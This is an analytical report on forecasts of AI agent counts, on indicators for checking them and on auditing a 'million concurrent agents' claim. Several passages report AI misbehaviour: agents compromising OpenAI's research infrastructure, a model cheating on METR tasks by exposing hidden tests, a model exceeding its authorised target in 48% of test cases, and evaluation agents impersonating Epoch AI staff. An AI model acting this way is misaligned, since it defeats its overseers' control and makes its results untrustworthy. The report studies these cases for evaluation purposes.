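The first statement can't be proven wrong because "someday" has no deadline. The second can be checked in 2036, although Huang hedged it with "hopefully" and only Nvidia could count the agents. He said that the agents would be "working around the clock", so the claim is about running agents and therefore about hardware. At one to five frontier agents per GB300, 7.5 million agents would need roughly 1.5 to 7.5 million of today's chips. If they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would need about 130,000. Nvidia makes the chips, so more agents would mean more sales for Huang's company.

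Other companies' ratios of agents to employees mean little without a definition of what is counted. SoftBank Corp. passed 100 agents per employee in the summer of 2025, more than ten years ahead of Huang's date for Nvidia, by counting everything its staff created. Angelo reports that the consulting firm McKinsey has about 25,000 agents and 40,000 employees, or about 0.6 agents per employee. OpenAI's research staff would have about one each if we counted only the hours their agents run. These figures don't show that SoftBank is far ahead of OpenAI in using AI.

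### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goals are about what an AI system can do. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the second goal as an AI that can handle entire research projects by itself. Neither phrase comes with a test for whether the goal has been met. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

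On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI judged its success by its own definition and measurements.

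Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that they also had far more computing power.

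The evidence about results is more limited. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Tasks of a few days, which the definition includes, are presumably harder. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote, so people were still deciding what to study.

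None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because an intern under human direction is allowed to need help. The definition matters, because these figures would not have shown success if Altman had promised a system that finishes a three-day task without help. Epoch AI's November test, which GPT-6.2 Astra failed, doesn't settle the question either, because it held the system to the standard of an employee, which is higher than an intern's. An outside evaluator could check the claim by giving the system multi-day research tasks and recording every human intervention, but would need access to OpenAI's internal tools.

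OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date and reports "strong progress" towards it. Its announcement sets no threshold for telling an automated researcher from a very good intern. Safety problems could push the date back. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The company writes that it doesn't yet know how to let AI improve itself fully while keeping it aligned, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

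OpenAI sells the coding agents whose use it measured, and it needs investors to fund a very large expansion of its data centres. But the announcement includes several unflattering details, such as the rate of human intervention, that a pure advertisement would have left out.

### Which claims could be judged

The dates for four company targets have passed, counting SoftBank Corp.'s summer campaign. Companies met two of them, the campaign target and OpenAI's intern target, and in both cases the company did the work itself and decided what counted. Salesforce and SoftBank missed, or almost certainly missed, their targets of a billion agents. Salesforce's depended on what its customers chose to do, and SoftBank's would have required 400 times as many agents as its employees created during the summer campaign. Four cases are too few to show whether companies usually meet their targets.

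The billion-agent targets had clear dates and a clear number, but nobody outside the companies could have confirmed that they were met. We can call them failures only because the published figures are so far below a billion that the choice of definition hardly matters. If Salesforce had announced 900 million or 1.1 billion agents, outsiders could not have checked the figure. IDC's forecasts for 2028 and 2029 may well be just as hard to check, since a modest change in what counts as "active" could determine whether the total reaches the forecast.

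Nearly all the public numbers are counts of agents created or running, and only OpenAI tried to measure what the agents can do. None of these claims was about agents cooperating on one task. Huang came closest, with 100 agents for each employee, but he didn't say whether they would work together.

Forecasters with no agents or chips to sell have given outsiders more to check. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* listed computing power, spending and revenue year by year, so readers could check those inputs well before they could check the agent counts. Epoch AI published its estimates as ranges and named the models behind them. Its agent counts could still be wrong, but readers will be able to see which input caused the error.

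## Milestones that can be checked

OpenAI could declare its research-intern target met because it had defined the target and measured the results itself. To judge such claims, outsiders need figures they can follow before and after the deadline. Seven indicators cover most of what a forecast of agent numbers depends on.

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Agents served per megawatt at a fixed service level | 91,507 at 20 tokens a second (June 2026) |
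| Cost | Price of one agent-hour at a fixed capability | Roughly $4.40, but for a changing mix of models (November 2026) |
| Use | Agents' share of all tokens | 79% on one large platform (November 2026) |
| Autonomy | Length of task, in human working time, that an agent finishes half the time | About one work week (November 2026) |
| Supervision | Agent-hours per hour of human work, and the share of output people accept | 3.1 agent-hours at OpenAI (August 2026) |
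| Coordination | Largest team that beats a smaller one on the same budget | No suitable comparison among the runs described so far |
| Reliability | Failed or rule-breaking sessions per thousand agent-hours | Only rates per test |

### Capacity and cost

Forkast's capacity figure is for GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. It helps predict how many agents a new data centre can serve once it has power. Artificial Analysis retests systems when new software comes out, so measured capacity can rise before any new chips arrive. The figure leaves out cooling and ordinary processors, and it would be misleading if applied to a larger model.

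The leaderboard now leads with total throughput, so a reader who wants a number of agents has to convert:

agents per megawatt = tokens per second per megawatt ÷ tokens per second for each agent

A typical agent in the test sends 27,000 tokens each turn and gets 150 back. At 20 tokens a second, the reply takes 7.5 seconds, and a one-second tool call brings the turn to 8.5 seconds. If we ignore the wait for the first token, each agent uses about 3,200 tokens of throughput a second. A system that handles 320 million tokens a second per megawatt would therefore serve about 100,000 agents per megawatt.

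Sellers usually charge by the token, so the price of an agent-hour also takes some arithmetic. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) has the necessary figures. OpenRouter is a service through which developers reach models from dozens of companies. In October, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, and the median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds, or about 424 requests an hour. In the week of November 9, agents paid $0.12 per million tokens:

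424 × 86,200 × $0.12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $4.38 an hour

The true average is probably lower, because one customer account may run several agents at once and some gaps are much longer than the median. Even $4.38 is far below the roughly $50 an hour that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Claude Fable 5.

A falling price per agent-hour predicts growth in use, because customers can afford to run more agents. The OpenRouter price for agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to an eighth of that in November, but part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to open-weight models, which are mostly cheaper, rose from 31% in December 2025 to 73%. A price series that holds capability fixed would track the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score.

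Even at a fixed score, an hour is an awkward unit because agents complete different amounts of work in that time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Sol therefore needs about twice as many agent-hours for each success. Astra could cost 50% more per hour and still be cheaper per successful task.

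### Agents' share of token traffic

On February 6, 2026, agents used more tokens than people on OpenRouter for the first time. By August 10, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). These are probably daily figures. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the platform's total for October at 790 trillion, or about 25 trillion a day. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 8% in October 2025 to 76% a year later.

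OpenRouter can't see who is sending a request, so each month it scores every API key (the code that identifies a customer's program) from 0 to 1 on seven signals, such as how often the program calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. It labels keys that score at least 0.5 as agentic and those below 0.25 as human. A person may still be closely supervising a key labeled agentic.

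Much of the traffic is agents rereading text, as Downing (2026) also stresses in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. According to 凤凰网, nearly 70% of the tokens in an average agent request came from the cache.

At OpenRouter's average prices, this rereading costs little. An uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. In an 86,200-token request that is 70% cached input, 29% new input and 1% output, the cached tokens account for only about a fifth of the cost. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Of these three measures, the share of spending is the best for judging how much customers value agents, while the share of tokens is a better guide to demand for memory.

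OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the world's inference, according to its co-founder Chris Clark, as reported by 凤凰网. A share that has already reached 79% can't rise much further, so it will soon stop being informative even if the number of agents keeps growing quickly.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures autonomy by the difficulty of the tasks agents can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people do each task first, and their time sets its length. An agent then tries the task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

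chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If b were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. The 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to anyone planning to run thousands of agents without checking their work.

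METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon should reach about four work weeks by the end of June 2027 and 13 by the end of that year. METR updates its figures irregularly, and each model takes at least a week or two to test.

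In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used this measure to predict a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The year's result of about a work week, or 40 hours, is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR has changed its tasks since then. Readers could see the error ten months early because Cotra had published a number, a date and a range.

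The horizon has several limits:

- It is not the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, and a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.
- Long tasks are scarce. In METR's previous set, only 31 of 228 took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.
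- Equal multiples aren't equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Cheating can distort the result. In testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model on the same setup. One trick was to submit code that revealed a task's hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

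A bigger problem is that most of the tasks are software jobs that can be checked automatically. METR's update added work that requires judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

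In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, a September estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours, while the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, a 133-fold and a 177-fold gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so it isn't a METR measurement. When he compared horizons for the same models, the gaps fell to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

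The 80% standard probably exaggerates the gap. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or badly described, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The gap looks smaller at 50%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Compared with a work week on METR's tasks, that is a gap of a little more than tenfold. METR's horizon is a good measure of progress on checkable work, but forecasters should not treat it as the length of an ordinary job that a company can hand to an agent.

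### Supervision, coordination and reliability

The supervision indicator predicts how far a company can expand its agents without hiring more people. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-hours per human hour is an average, and the heaviest users are far above it. Udinmwen reports that one researcher's agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day. At $50 an agent-hour, that would pay for about 19 agents running around the clock. The human hours in OpenAI's ratio also include people who don't review agents' work. OpenAI published figures on its agents' work in September and November 2026 but has no fixed schedule for doing so.

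A company can raise the number of agents per reviewer by reviewing less, so this figure should be reported with the share of output that people accept. Passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee acceptance. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

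The useful measure of coordination is the size of the largest team of agents that outperforms a team a tenth its size when both have the same model and total budget. Forecasters could use it to predict whether spare capacity can speed up one big project or only serve more customers. None of the experiments and company runs described so far made that comparison. The measure could also be misleading, because a team size that works for formal proofs may fail for software.

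Reliability needs a count of bad sessions and a count of hours:

rate = 1,000 × failed or rule-breaking sessions ÷ agent-hours

Companies and testers mostly publish either a count of bad events or the rate of such events on a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a test of difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Epoch AI reported three events in October in which agents from an outside evaluation probed its website and impersonated staff. Neither figure can be converted into a rate per agent-hour. This lack of data is part of a wider pattern, as Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of agents.

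The denominator matters because even a low rate produces many failures when many agents are running. At one rule-breaking session per thousand agent-hours, a million agents would produce 1,000 such sessions an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 agent-hours without a failure, which would cost about $150,000 with Fable 5. This assumes that failures are independent, but Vaid's experiments showed that cheating spreads within a team, so the tester would also need many separate teams.

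### Which indicators move first

Capacity and cost usually change first, because better serving software can improve both within weeks. Use changes later, as customers respond to lower prices. The time horizon also changes early, because METR can test a model around its release. Companies may need months to learn which real jobs the model can do.

The share of accepted work comes later, and the number of agents per reviewer should rise only after people trust the results. Public figures on coordination and reliability will probably appear last, because they require expensive comparisons or long records. Forecasters who look only at the early indicators will tend to expect useful work too soon, while waiting for the late ones means missing most of the growth in capacity.

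### What a checkable claim includes

A claim about agent numbers needs eight parts. Leaving one out can change its meaning enormously.

| Part | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Lowest, average or peak, and whether subagents count | In the TraceLab pattern, 12 times as many sessions are open as are working |
| Model quality | A minimum score on a named test | DeepSeek V4 Pro allows 11 to 58 times as many agents as frontier models |
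| Service level | Minimum speed, maximum wait and session length | One Vera Rubin system served 5 requests at 161 tokens a second or 1,536 at 32 |
| Duration | An hour, a month or a year | An hour of a million Fable 5 agents costs about $50 million, a year about $438 billion |
| Shared or separate tasks | The largest group working on one job | Published teams have about 2,000 agents at most |
| Outcome measure | What counts as finished, and who accepts it | Maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed tests |
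| Budget | Total tokens, money and human time | A larger team may win only because it spends more |
| Verification | Who checks, and what records they see | Only Salesforce could have counted its billion agents |

Duration belongs on the list because a company could afford to run a million frontier agents for an afternoon long before it could afford to run them all year. A year would cost $438 billion, nearly seven times Anthropic's annual revenue rate in October 2026.

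### Auditing "one million concurrent agents by 2028"

Taken literally, this claim may already be true. On GB300 chips, a million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20 tokens a second would need only about 11 megawatts of accelerator power. The number of agents actually running may also have passed a million. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. If 79% of those came from agents and each agent used 36.5 million tokens an hour, as in the price calculation, about 32,000 agents were running at any moment. If OpenRouter handles 1% of the world's inference, as Clark estimated, about 3 million were running worldwide. OpenRouter's share has probably grown since that estimate, which would lower the total.

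To be a real forecast, the claim needs a named operator and a standard. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, so this audit uses the stricter deadline of December 31, 2027. Suppose a large AI laboratory made the claim.

#### Capacity

The testable version is that the laboratory can serve a million concurrent agents throughout December 2027 on a model at least as capable as Claude Fable 5.2. Three quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must start within 10 seconds. Sessions must be as long as those in AgentX, and only chips reserved for agents count.

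A laboratory would need between 200,000 and 1 million GB300 chips to run 1 million frontier agents at once, if each chip serves one to five agents. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 680,000 GB300s at the end of 2025, if one GB300 equals 2.5 H100s. The number of agents each chip serves is therefore more uncertain than whether a leading laboratory can get the chips.

To check a laboratory's claim that it can run a million agents at once, an outside tester could replay sessions on randomly chosen racks and multiply the average number of agents per rack by an audited count of racks. Testing 1% of the capacity for an hour would use about $500,000 of agent time at Fable 5's price. The laboratory should also run all million agents together for an hour, since network and processor limits may appear only at full scale. A measured total below one million would refute the claim, however many sessions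 the laboratory had open.

#### Cooperation

This milestone requires a million agents to finish one named job at least twice as fast as 100,000 agents, with the same model and total spending, and both results must pass the same checks. Even this modest speedup from ten times as many agents is demanding under Amdahl's law. Suppose the job takes a million agent-hours and 8 of those hours can't be split. The smaller team needs 18 hours (8 + 10) and the larger one needs 9 (8 + 1), so the larger team is twice as fast. If more than 8 hours can't be split, the speedup is less than twofold.

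A large formal proof would be a fair choice because Lean can check the result. Each team's work would cost about $50 million at Fable 5's price, or $4.4 million at OpenRouter's average. The laboratory would have to publish both runs, including spending and failed attempts, to confirm the claim. A million agents working on separate customer requests would not be evidence for the claim.

#### Useful work

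The strictest version is that in the last quarter of 2027, the agents do as much accepted work as a million people working eight hours a day. Human time spent on checking and repairs has to come off the total:

net work = accepted tasks × human hours per task − hours of review and repair

Suppose a million agents each try four three-hour tasks a day. If people accepted all the work without review, it would equal 12 million hours, or the work of 1.5 million people. At the 46% success rate OpenAI found on tasks of about this length, the accepted work comes to 5.5 million hours. Reviewing each of the 4 million attempts for half an hour takes 2 million hours, which leaves 3.5 million hours, or the work of about 440,000 people. The laboratory would also need 250,000 full-time reviewers. To reach the equivalent of a million workers, it would have to raise the success rate to 83%, or to 72% if it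 cut each review to ten minutes.

An auditor could draw 400 tasks at random, including failed ones, and ask independent experts to accept or reject each result and estimate how long a person would have taken. That sample gives the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried something similar on a small scale with Epoch AI's own tasks.

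#### Checkpoints for 2027

The capacity figures below assume that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year towards the target. The acceptance rates start at 46% and rise in equal steps, with half an hour of review per attempt.

| Date | Capacity | Cooperation | Accepted share of three-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 400,000 agents | 1,000 agents beat 100 | 55% |
| June 30 | 540,000 agents | 10,000 beat 1,000 | 65% |
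| September 30 | 740,000 agents | 100,000 beat 10,000 | 74% |
| December 31 | 1 million agents | 1 million beat 100,000 | 83% |

A missed capacity checkpoint would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because chips arrive in large batches and a later batch could make up the shortfall. Chips shipped after September would probably come too late, though, since they usually take one or two quarters to enter service. A missed cooperation checkpoint would be much stronger evidence. If 10,000 agents couldn't outperform 1,000 by the summer, there would be little reason to expect a million to outperform 100,000 by December. A laboratory that missed the acceptance rate for useful work could still recover by cutting review time or giving its agents more tasks.

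### How a company could game the test

The easiest way to inflate a count of running agents is to include idle sessions. The remedy is to count a session only while the model is writing or a tool is running, with a time limit on tool calls so that an agent can't qualify by running a command that does nothing for hours.

A company could also inflate the count by running a tiny model, or a good model with most of its reasoning switched off. Requiring a minimum score guards against this only if the tested model is the one running the agents. The tester should therefore hide scored problems among the replayed sessions during the load test, and reject the count if accuracy drops under load.

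Counting subagents can also inflate the total. If an agent hands ten small searches to subagents, the count can rise from one to eleven without any more work being done. An accurate report would list main agents and subagents separately, along with their total tokens.

In a cooperation test, the company has an incentive to make the smaller team perform badly, perhaps by running it on one overloaded computer. An outside group should be allowed to tune the smaller team on the same budget. Both sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, so that the company can't repeat the large run until it gets a lucky result.

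A company can inflate its measure of useful work by choosing easier tasks. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. An even mix of the two gives a success rate of 52%. If four in five tasks are checks on training runs, the rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the agents. The company should fix the mix in advance and publish a rate for each type of task. Reviewers might also accept bad work to save time, so the auditor should recheck the sample a month later and subtract any work that people have since had to undo.

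A company can lower its reported rate of rule-breaking by monitoring less. To correct for this, a tester can plant known violations in the records and see how many the monitors catch. If they catch 60 of 100, the tester should divide the company's reported rate by 0.6.
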